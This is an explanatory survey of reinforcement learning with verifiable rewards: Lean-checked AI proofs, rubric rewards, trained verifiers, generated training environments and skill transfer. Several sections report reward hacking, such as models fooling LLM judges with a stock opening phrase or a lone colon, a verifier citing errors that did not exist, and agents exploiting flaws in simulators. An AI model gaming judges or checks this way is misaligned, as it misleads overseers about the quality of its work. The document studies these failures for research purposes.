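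The accounts differ on whether Lean's official kernel had accepted the exported proof. The communities list it among the checkers that did, whereas Maier reports that its run on the full export was still unfinished on the morning of 22 November. By then Lean's own checker had accepted every module, and four independent kernels had accepted the export. The discrepancy became less important on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* reports that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein finished checking it the next day and that the software found no errors. Alpöge has said that he was joking when he wrote that a prose version exceeded 250,000 pages.

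The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis has passed about as strong a check as exists, but human review of its explanation lags far behind. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes attempts to write the proof out in ordinary mathematical language, one of them 1,687 pages long. AI did much of the writing, and nobody had completed a full independent review by the start of December. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

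The result strongly supports Wei's law for mathematics. It also shows that a checker can be useful after training, because it lets people accept an argument that no referee has followed. The result is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

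### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Those October results show that a Lean proof supports a paper's main result only if the code states that result correctly. OpenAI released 722 papers, some with Lean code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns that readers should test AI-generated Lean code before trusting it, and that in many cases nobody had yet done so systematically. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, he counts around 38 of 290 theorems for which the accompanying code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

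A statement can also be accurate but answer a smaller question than the public thinks. OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the proof establishes a weak form of existence that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. Lean cannot settle such a dispute, because the disagreement is about what mathematicians were asking for.

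Lean can accept a formal proof even when the written argument it was translated from is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to turn the argument into Lean, it found the correct factors and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted.

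They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and uses a different argument. The theorem could still be true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

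This mismatch matters for training. If a developer rewarded a model's prose whenever another model could turn it into valid Lean, the translator might repair mistakes in the prose, and the first model would receive full reward despite them. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, strictly harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can solve in every case. This worst-case result rules out a method that works for every text, but not one that works for most ordinary papers.

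The labour needed to formalize mathematics is falling quickly. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the start-up Axiom Math used AI agents to turn the Stacks Project, a reference work of 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines per page. Mathematicians call the ratio of a formal proof's length to the written proof's length the de Bruijn factor. If a page holds 45 lines, the factor here is about 46. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, the factor is probably very large in that field too, which would explain why people have formalized little of it. The length of formal proofs is less of an obstacle when machines can write thousands of lines with little human labour.

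Outside mathematics, the specification is the harder part. Mehta mentions that researchers in France have used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. This method can show that a program follows its rules, but not that the benefit is set at the right level or helps children. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that any proof that an AI system is safe depends on a model of the world, and someone still has to show that this model is accurate enough. A legal brief has the same difficulty, because its strength depends on how a judge will read it.

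### Marking with a rubric

Even when nobody can formalize a piece of work, it may be possible to grade it against a list of criteria. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that people will attach checklists to their documents, with language models confirming that the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent and the central idea is new. The same kind of checklist can supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

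Gunjal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each of many thousands of questions in medicine and science, a strong language model wrote a rubric based on a reference answer. The rubric might require a doctor's reply to name the likely diagnosis and penalize it for omitting a warning. A smaller model then attempted each question several times, a judge model scored the attempts against the rubric, and GRPO, the training method described earlier, adjusted the weights. One way to combine the criteria is a weighted average:

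r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose a rubric for a legal brief gives 5 points for applying the controlling precedent, 3 for answering the other side's best argument and 1 for stating the remedy sought. A brief that meets every criterion except the second earns 6/9, or 0.67. In the version that worked best, the judge instead reads the whole rubric and gives a single overall score.

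The best rubric method improved scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by up to about 30% in relative terms over the main baseline, which used a judge that rated answers without a rubric. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but a model applies them. The experiment therefore shows that training on one set of rubrics raises scores on another, better set. This is useful, but it doesn't show that doctors would find the answers better.

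*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel et al., December 2025) trains a model to write research plans. Another model first extracted research goals and matching rubrics from published papers. During training, a frozen copy of the original model graded the plans against these rubrics. Human experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for machine-learning research. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the goals, and approved of 84% of the rubric items.

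This is evidence that rubrics can improve work whose quality is disputed. But the experts only read the plans, and nobody carried them out, so a plan that looked thorough could have won even if it relied on an experiment that would fail. Rubrics also reward only what their writers thought to include. A rubric that checks only whether a legal brief answers the other side's argument gives two briefs equal credit even if only one answer would persuade a judge.

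### Training the verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, replaces the fixed judge with one that learns. It deals with proofs written in ordinary language. Comparing final answers is not enough to check these proofs, because a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and many problems have no numerical answer.

DeepSeek had experts grade machine-written proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor errors, and 0 if fatally flawed. It then trained a verifier to write a critique of a proof and predict the expert's grade. But the verifier could still earn reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while citing an error that did not exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to judge whether the critiques were justified, and added its scores to the verifier's reward. The average quality of the critiques rose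 from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the grades, though the second model itself scored that quality.

DeepSeek then used the verifier to reward a proof-writing model, and also rewarded that model for assessing its own proofs honestly. As the model improved, its proofs became harder to grade. To grade them, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each proof and checked the faults it reported. In the last rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human graders altogether.

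Using a large amount of computing power on each problem, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. DeepSeek reported these results itself, and the competitions' official juries did not grade them. But competition proofs are short enough for outside mathematicians to read, so these results are better evidence of the system's ability than a score from the verifier used to train it.

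### When the judge is the target

The main objection to model judges is that they are also vulnerable to reward hacking. Their scores are only approximately right, and a model in training needs to find just one kind of bad answer that they score highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to grade every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" judge model as a substitute for human opinion and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against a small judge and tracked both scores. The small judge's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. When they optimized by generating many answers and keeping the one that the small judge liked best, the gold score followed this curve:

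R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are fitted constants. Specifically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain in quality peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. For reinforcement learning the curve is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. The peak was higher when the small judge had more parameters or more training examples.

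The measurements come from 2022 models, and the gold judge was itself a model, so the shape of the curve is more informative than its scale. The shape also matters for interpreting the rubric experiments, because a comparison at the end of one training run, like Goel and colleagues', can show that quality rose but not how close the model was to the peak. Training ten times as long on the same rubrics might produce much better plans or much worse ones.

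Newer judges can fail more abruptly. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the model had learned to write only an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". The judge was a language model that was supposed to compare each response with a reference answer, but it often accepted these phrases. Some judges even accepted a lone colon. The researchers repaired much of the weakness by training a judge on examples of the trick, but this fix requires someone to notice the trick first.

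Defenders of model judges reply that the judges can improve too, since the same progress that produces better solvers produces better critics. In DeepSeek's system, the two improved together. But this defense holds only if judges get better at finding faults at least as fast as solvers get better at hiding them. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* identifies a similar disagreement, over whether checking solutions is generally easy, as the main difference between its author's expectations and those of the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

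It also assumes that the judge's errors are not the same every time. Suppose a verifier misses a certain fault in 20% of its readings. If the readings are independent, the chance that eight of them all miss it is 0.2⁸, or about three in a million. But if the verifier lacks the knowledge to recognize the fault, all eight will miss it, and so may a second model trained on the same data. Repeated grading removes random errors but not these systematic ones, which are more dangerous, as they are with faulty tests.

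In mathematics, developers can find such shared errors. Once someone points out a false step in a proof, a competent reader can usually confirm the error, and a formal proof can settle any remaining doubts. Developers can therefore keep testing a judge against something more reliable, even as the judge improves. For legal briefs, they could use the opinions of experienced lawyers, who are expensive and sometimes disagree. For research plans, they could carry out a sample and check whether the judge had ranked them correctly, but this takes as long as the research itself. For national policies, they have mostly opinions to test against, so if the judge and the model came to share an error about what works, further training could reinforce it without anyone noticing.

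## Training data from machine-made environments

The laboratories' bet requires far more environments than people can easily build by hand, so much depends on its second premise, that machines can build them. Machines can already do this very cheaply. One published system, EnvScaler, writes a small simulated business, with a database and tools, for about a dollar. It is less clear how much a model learns from environments this cheap.

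### Three kinds of growth

Researchers use the phrase "environment scaling" loosely. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things it can mean. In a simulated shop, for example, trajectory scaling means having the model attempt the same refund ten thousand times instead of a thousand. Task scaling means writing more tasks for the same shop, such as exchanges and cancelled orders. The paper reserves "environment scaling" for building environments that work differently, such as a clinic's booking system or a shop where a manager must approve every refund.

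Besides the states, actions and rules described earlier, their definition of an environment covers what an agent can observe and the signals it gets back, such as test results. A new environment has to differ in at least one of these, and in a way that an agent could notice. To make this exact, they measure the distance between two environments E and E′:

d(E, E′) = sup over π of D( P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′) )

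Here π is a way of behaving, z is the record of observations, actions and signals over a fixed number of steps, and D measures how much two probability distributions differ. The formula uses the behaviour that best distinguishes the two environments. Two shops that run different programs but always respond the same way have a distance of zero, so they count as one environment.

Zhang and colleagues argue in a position paper that more attempts and more tasks only make an agent competent under one set of rules, and that its performance often collapses when the rules change. They do not test this claim, but the distinction between tasks and environments is useful for interpreting the numbers other papers report, because a collection of ten thousand "environments" may be ten thousand tasks that share one set of rules.

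### One generated environment

Putting jobs in order when some depend on others makes a simple environment. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the tasks that take long reasoning to solve but only simple rules to check. The version here is invented.

At difficulty level d, the generator creates d + 4 jobs and shuffles them into a hidden order. For each pair of jobs, it makes the earlier one a prerequisite of the later one with probability one half. All the prerequisites agree with the hidden order, so at least one valid order exists. The generator discards the hidden order and prints the prerequisites in random sequence. At level 1, it might produce five jobs, A to E, and five prerequisites: C before A, C before E, A before B, E before D, and B before D.

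The model must answer with a complete order. The verifier checks that each job appears exactly once and that every prerequisite comes before the job that needs it. The order C, E, A, B, D passes. The order C, A, B, D, E fails because D comes before E. Three of the 120 possible orders are valid, so a verifier that compared answers with one stored solution would reject the other two.

With 30 jobs there are about 2.7 × 10³² possible orders, but the verifier has at most 435 rules to check. A program could also find a valid order quickly, though the model has to do it by reasoning if the environment does not let it run code. Checking stays fast even when the problem is hard for programs too. For example, if each job takes a certain time, several teams can work at once, and everything must finish by a deadline, finding a schedule is an NP-complete problem. This means that nobody knows a method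 that is fast in every case. The generator can avoid this difficulty by inventing a finished schedule and deriving the jobs, prerequisites and deadline from it. The verifier only has to go through the model's schedule once.

Setting the difficulty takes more care than designing the check. Adding jobs usually makes the puzzle harder, but if the generator adds too few prerequisites, almost any order is valid and the model can pass by guessing.

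### Whether more environments help

For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 environments of this kind by hand, including Sudoku, sorting and problems adapted from programming competitions. Many work backwards. In one, the generator creates a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The verifier checks the answer by differentiating it, which is routine and avoids integration.

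The program adjusts the difficulty of each environment separately, based on the model's performance. Training starts at level 0. When the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the highest level in use, the program adds the next level, dropping the lowest if there would be more than four. When Zeng and colleagues instead kept a sorting environment at its easiest levels, the share of problems with both right and wrong attempts fell to zero and learning stopped. When they used levels 0 to 100 throughout, learning continued, but only a small share of the problems had a suitable difficulty.

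This removes one of the supply problems, since a generator doesn't run out of harder problems as the model improves. The 90% threshold is cautious, though. Li and colleagues estimate that an update at a 90% pass rate is worth about a sixteenth as much as one at the ideal pass rate of a third.

To test whether variety matters, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing and drew 50 problems from each. They trained four small models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the remaining environments, with each larger set including the smaller ones. Every model did better in the held-out environments after training on more environments. Even a single environment can produce unlimited problems, so the improvement must have come from variety rather than the amount of data.

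However, the held-out environments were a random sample of the same 400, so the same people had made them in the same style as the training environments. In nearly all 400, the model reads a puzzle and writes an answer, so they are arguably closer to 400 kinds of task than to 400 worlds, in Zhang and colleagues' terms.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a model on all 400 environments and tested it on outside benchmarks. The model had 1.5 billion weights and had already stopped improving on a set of 136,000 problems. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continued training on the old problems raised the average by only 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing power. Some of that advantage may come from giving the model any new material after it had stopped improving on the old.

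People built all of these environments. Zeng and colleagues had tried to have leading models build them, but found it hard to keep the questions unambiguous and the verifiers robust. ReSyn, a system from He and colleagues, uses a model to write the environments. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 topics and had it write eight environments for each. In a second round of prompts, a model judged the code and sent faulty environments back for repair. He and colleagues then discarded any environment where raising the difficulty setting did not lower the pass rate. This left 418 of the roughly 800 environments.

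Training with verifiers written by the machine raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, from 65.9 to 75.2. The score reached only 68.8 when the machine instead reasoned out the answers itself and training rewarded agreement with them. When the machine computed the answers with code, the score reached 74.9.

He and colleagues also varied the number of environments while keeping the number of problems at about 16,000:

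| Environments | Problems in each | BIG-Bench Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 65.9 |
| 25 | 640 | 71.2 |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9 |
| 400 | 40 | 75.2 |

Training on the largest collection of environments clearly gave the best results, but training on 25 environments worked better than training on 100. Each size was tested with only one random selection, so the dip at 100 could be due to which environments were selected. The results support training on a variety of environments, but they don't establish that performance rises steadily with the number of environments.

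Variety could also have raised the BIG-Bench Hard score by covering the test's topics, without making the model a better reasoner in general. To choose the topics for the environments, He and colleagues showed a model one problem from each of the test's 23 tasks and asked it for keywords. A collection of 400 environments is more likely than one of 25 to include something similar to each task. The gains on mathematics tests, which supplied no topics, suggest that coverage is not the whole explanation. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the score rose from 9.8 to 14.0.

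### Worlds with tools and lasting state

Most paid work, unlike a puzzle with one final answer, involves actions that change what the worker can do next. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates worlds with this property. A language model takes tasks from existing collections and infers what kind of system each would take place in, such as an online shop or a file store. It then plans the data, rules and tools and writes them as a program. The 191 finished worlds have an average of about 19 tools each.

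One model then tests each world with 100 calls, some of them deliberately wrong, such as a request to delete a file that doesn't exist. A second model inspects the code and the resulting changes to judge whether the world responded correctly. Song and colleagues kept worlds that handled at least 85% of these calls correctly, so an accepted world may still respond incorrectly fairly often. Finally, a model fills the database, sets tasks and writes small functions that check the final state. The reward is the share of these functions that return "true", so partly finished work earns some credit and any method that produces the right result is accepted.

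At average prices of $1.02 per world and $0.06 per task, all 191 worlds and 7,000 tasks would cost about $640, the price of a single hand-made task. This estimate excludes the cost of rejected worlds.

Training on the tasks improved models with up to 8 billion weights on three tests of tool use. The gains were smallest on Tau-Bench, where an agent has to reason about complicated company rules. Most of the improvement came with the first 20 worlds, and it continued more slowly after that. Song and colleagues also compared training on the half of the worlds most similar to those in one test with training on the least similar half, and found little difference. This is some evidence against the coverage explanation, though they measured similarity only from descriptions of the topics and tools. The models had first learned by imitating a larger model's attempts, and reinforcement learning without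 this step produced smaller gains.

Computer-use tasks are harder to generate because the agent works from screenshots of ordinary software. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model proposes a task and writes a verifier for it, a second reviews both without running them, and a third tries the task on a running Linux desktop. If the trained model fails a task, the system finds the first wrong step and makes easier tasks from parts of the original. If the model succeeds, the system chains several tasks into a harder one.

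This produced over 24,000 candidate tasks, of which nearly 3,000 passed every filter. Not all of the rejected tasks were broken, since the filters also removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model. In a small audit, the remaining verifiers agreed with human experts on 82.5% of attempts. If they accepted 17.5% of bad attempts and rejected 17.5% of good ones, J, the measure of verifier quality introduced earlier, would be 0.65. That is enough for training to work if the errors are random, but not if the model finds a pattern in them.

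Training on these tasks raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 41.8% to 68.7% on OSWorld, a test of desktop work on which people score 72.4%. The generated tasks come from OSWorld's own ten application areas, so this is mainly task scaling. The result shows that a small model can become good at familiar software through machine-made practice, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could handle software it has never used.

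*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (October 2026) applies the idea to office work. Its system, WorkForge, starts from experts' descriptions of their workflows. A teacher, for example, might describe how to compare students' answers with a standard and group the errors. The system finds suitable real files on the web, puts them in a folder, extracts facts from them, and uses those facts to write the task and its verifier. The resulting 16,665 tasks cover 40 professional fields. Each task has an average of 42 files and 22 marking criteria. A program checks the definite criteria, and a language model judges the rest.

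Selecting training attempts with both a program and a judge worked better than using either alone. In an experiment with 1,000 recorded attempts per group, a model trained on attempts selected using both scored 15.4 on APEX, a test of professional tasks, compared with 10.9 using the program alone and 11.2 using the judge alone. One likely reason is that the two checks make different mistakes, so when one scores an attempt too highly, the other often gives it a lower score.

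WorkForge's models learned by imitating successful attempts, not by reinforcement learning, and they picked up habits specific to the harness, the software around the model. On one test run in the Claude Code harness, a model trained on attempts made in that harness scored 24.2, while a model trained in another harness, OpenClaw, scored 16.1. The OpenClaw-trained model scored higher on a different test run in OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence on particular rules, which appeared even though the training tasks covered 40 fields.

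### A designer that learns with the solver

In all these systems the model that writes the environments stays the same while its pupil improves. SPADE, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, trains both, and they are the same model in two roles. As designer, it writes an environment as a program, together with a hint that helps with the task but doesn't give the answer away. As solver, it attempts the environment several times with the hint and several times without. The designer's reward depends on the difference:

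regret = average reward with the hint − average reward without it

Regret is close to zero if the solver always succeeds, or if it fails even with the hint. It is high when the task is possible but the solver cannot yet do it reliably without the hint. In one generated environment for adjusting audio settings, the average reward was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, for a regret of 0.35. Regret accounts for 40% of the designer's reward, and the other 60% favours environments where the solver succeeds 40–60% of the time.

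Even late in training, only about a third of the designer's new environments were suitably difficult, meaning that the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time. The designer also depends on human writing for variety. Each round, Liu and colleagues show it passages from web pages and textbooks. With these passages, the environments scored 0.68 on a diversity scale where 1 means all of them are completely different. Without the passages, the score was 0.04 because the designer kept writing nearly the same program.

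Training on SPADE's games raised a 30-billion-weight model's average score on eight tests from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 after training on the RLVE environments. Scores rose by about 13 points on the four tests made up of generated puzzles much like those games, but by only about 3 on the other four, which cover competition mathematics, science and coding. Training in generated environments can also lower scores, as the RLVE environments did for this model in competition mathematics.

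### What small models can show

| Source | Starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | BFCL multi-turn (tool use) | 28.9 | 41.9 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | OSWorld (desktop work) | 41.8 | 68.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Average of eight tests | 50.2 | 58.3 |
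| *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | GDPval (office work) | 45.5 | 73.6 |
| *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* | Qwen3.5-27B | GDPval (office work) | 79.4 | 82.4 |

The number before the "B" in each name is the model's weight count in billions. These models perform far worse than frontier models. After training on WorkForge's tasks, the 35-billion-weight model passed 9.2% of the APEX tasks, up from 0.6%, while Claude Opus 5.0 passed 42.7%.

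The gains may shrink for stronger models. In the last two rows, which use the same training tasks, a model that had only been pretrained gained 28 points, while one that had already learned to act as an agent gained 3. Much of the larger gain probably came from learning skills that every frontier model already has, such as exploring a folder and calling a tool.

A second difficulty is that the model that wrote the environments was often much stronger than the model trained in them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ReSyn's environments for a model with 7 billion weights, and GPT-4.1 was among the models that wrote EnvScaler's. A leading laboratory has no stronger model to write environments for its best one. Verifiers help because a model can write a check for a problem it can't solve, but the model in training may still be able to exploit flaws in a verifier written by its equal. SPADE is the most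 relevant evidence, since its designer is no stronger than its solver. Its lead over the RLVE environments was 1.6 points for the smallest model, 1.7 for the middle one and 5.3 for the largest. That is encouraging, but the last figure is partly due to the RLVE-trained model's losses in mathematics, and three sizes are too few to show a trend. Frontier laboratories may have better unpublished results.

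### Learned simulators

A program can only contain rules that a person or model has written down. A learned simulator instead uses a neural network to predict what the agent will observe, given the history so far and the agent's next action. Developers can train such a network on recordings, or instruct a language model to act as a shop's computer. Learned simulators can therefore imitate things that are hard to program, such as an annoyed customer or a folding cloth. Zhang and colleagues say they have broader coverage than coded environments but take extra work to keep controllable and valid.

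Song and colleagues chose programs because language models that simulate an environment invent things and contradict themselves from one call to the next. These errors are especially harmful in training because the model being trained can learn from them. Suppose it requests a refund for order 7731, which does not exist. A program looks the order up and returns an error. A language model simulating the shop may reply that it has issued the refund, because refund requests usually end that way. If the verifier relies on that reply, the attempt earns the reward, and training makes the model more likely to invent order numbers. The model cannot tell which of the simulator's responses would also occur in a real shop.

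In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a neural network's imitation of a video game. In one version, the agent survived for nearly the maximum of 2,100 time steps because it had found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. In the real game it lasted about 190 steps, no better than an agent that moved at random. When they made the simulator's predictions more random, the trick stopped working reliably, and the agents they trained did much better in the real game.

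Small errors also add up over long tasks. If a simulator predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, only about 37% of 100-step attempts will be error-free. Models exploit bugs in coded environments too, but once someone finds a bug, fixing the code removes it from every later attempt. An error in a neural network is harder to isolate, and retraining the network to remove it may introduce others. A sensible compromise is to keep the database and the verifier in code and use a learned simulator only for the parts that involve conversation. EnvScaler does this in some of its training material, where a language model plays the user.

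### The world outside the simulator

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed object to training on machine-made environments at all. According to their big world hypothesis, the world is many orders of magnitude larger than any agent in it, so an agent can't store the right action for every situation and has to keep learning from the ones it meets. Faster computers don't solve this, because the world contains other people and other computers, and it becomes more complicated as they do. Any simulator is tiny compared with such a world, and Sutton and Javed consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

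Experiments show that synthetic environments can teach models useful things. Training on generated games made SPADE's models better at science questions that appeared in none of the games. A simulator can be useful without containing the whole world, just as a flight simulator helps pilots without reproducing every airport, as long as it teaches something that remains true outside.

The more careful version of the objection is that no stock of simulators can replace learning from the world itself. The experiments barely address this claim, because the tests were also closed tasks with fixed marking, and several were simulators. But some of the results support it. WorkForge built folders twice from the same descriptions of work, once with files from the web and once with files that a language model wrote. The folders with web files held 5.4 times as many files and 2.4 times as many file types.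 This measures how much the language model left out, though it does not prove that real folders train better models. SPADE's designer likewise produced little variety until it received human documents. Both systems work partly because they include real-world material in their simulations.

Sutton and David Silver also wrote the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which Liu and colleagues cite in support of their approach. Silver and Sutton argue that human-written data is running out as a source of progress, and that agents will learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. They mean long-running experience in the real world rather than in machine-made environments, with rewards based on real outcomes such as a person's heart rate or exam results. They treat simulation as an earlier era that produced superhuman players of board games but did not carry over to open-ended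 problems with unclear rewards.

One of their main examples suggests how to reconcile the two positions. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This data is machine-made, but the checker applies the actual rules of mathematics, not a simulation of them. Likewise, an agent that learns to install a program on the Linux desktops in Lv and colleagues' system has installed a real program. The big world objection has little force against such environments, apart from doubts about which tasks the machine sets.

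A generated shop is an intermediate case. Its database behaves like a real one, but a language model made up its refund policy and customers. The objection is strongest where the result depends on how people or physical things respond, because the environment contains only somebody's guess about those responses. WorkForge imports real material, which works only when that material is available, and it lists proprietary and sensitive fields as a limitation. Machines can therefore supply environments for programming and mathematics almost without limit, and for general office work at a modest cost. To build one around a hospital's records or a company's internal disputes, a laboratory would first need access to the real material.

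## Whether trained skills carry over to untrained work

A laboratory without access to a hospital's records cannot train a model on them, but it can hope that a model trained elsewhere will work well at the hospital. This is the third premise of the bet, and it covers several kinds of transfer. Suppose a model has practised handling refunds in a simulated shop. Near transfer means it handles new refunds better. Far transfer means it also improves in another domain, such as scheduling a clinic's appointments. Transfer to longer tasks means that, after practising ten-minute jobs, it can complete a week-long one, such as reconciling the shop's accounts.

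A benchmark can make one kind of transfer look like another. If a model trains on competition mathematics and then improves on a physics exam, the subject is new, but the exam still consists of short questions with one right answer, and much of the work is algebra. Problem length causes a similar confusion. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) points out that researchers often measure a model's ability to combine skills by the number of skills a problem requires, which grows with the problem's length. A model that moves from three-part to five-part problems may have learned to combine skills in new ways, or only to carry out more steps.

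### New abilities or greater reliability

How far transfer can reach depends partly on what RLVR does to a model. It might teach new abilities, or it might make the model use more reliably what it already learned in pretraining. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the model many attempts. If its pass rate on a problem is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

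pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt nearly always fails on a single try, but it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. The model can therefore be nearly useless at the problem in practice and still count as able to solve it.

A hypothetical benchmark has two problems, and the base model (the model before RL) solves each of them 2% of the time. RL raises the pass rate on the first to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 2%. If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the base model is ahead from about 35 attempts per problem onwards. At 256 attempts it scores 99.4%, while the trained model stays at 50%.

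Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by RLVR, on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell. The base models could also solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' abilities come from the base model and don't exceed it.

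The base models probably weren't just guessing. Guessing could produce correct answers in the AIME competition, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. But when Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems it rarely solved, they found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. That sample is small, though the crossover also appeared on coding tasks, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

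They left open whether much longer training would change the result. The best-known reply is *ProRL* (May 2025). According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), ProRL's developers trained a model of 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and it found solution strategies that its base model had lacked. But according to *BroRL* (2025), a later version of the model stopped improving after 3,000 steps, and further steps eventually made it worse. It began to improve again when the researchers gave it 512 attempts at each problem.

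Studies from 2026 have found both effects, sometimes in the same model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 12 and 14 billion weights on mathematics. In most cases, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the 14-billion-weight base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues say this fits ProRL, since coverage tends to expand where the base model was weak. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a coding benchmark.

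*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the average did not show the gain. Part of this change must be luck. A model with a 0.2% pass rate on a problem has about a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and would then have a 40% chance of solving it in another 256 attempts without any training. More convincing evidence comes from a further experiment, in which training only on the problems that were hardest for the model raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on those it already solved often could lower it. The loss of coverage may therefore come largely from continued training on problems the model can no longer learn from.

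Evidence from large commercial models is more limited. Meta reported in April 2026 that pass@1 and pass@16 both rose steadily during the RL training of its model Muse Spark. But Meta measured both on the training data, and sixteen attempts are too few to show a crossover that usually appears with more attempts.

The two sides also disagree less than their wording suggests. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the pass rate becomes 35%. The model has learned no new steps, but it can now solve a problem that it could not solve before in any practical sense. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the gains from RLVR in this way, arguing that training makes existing skills reliable enough to work in long sequences.

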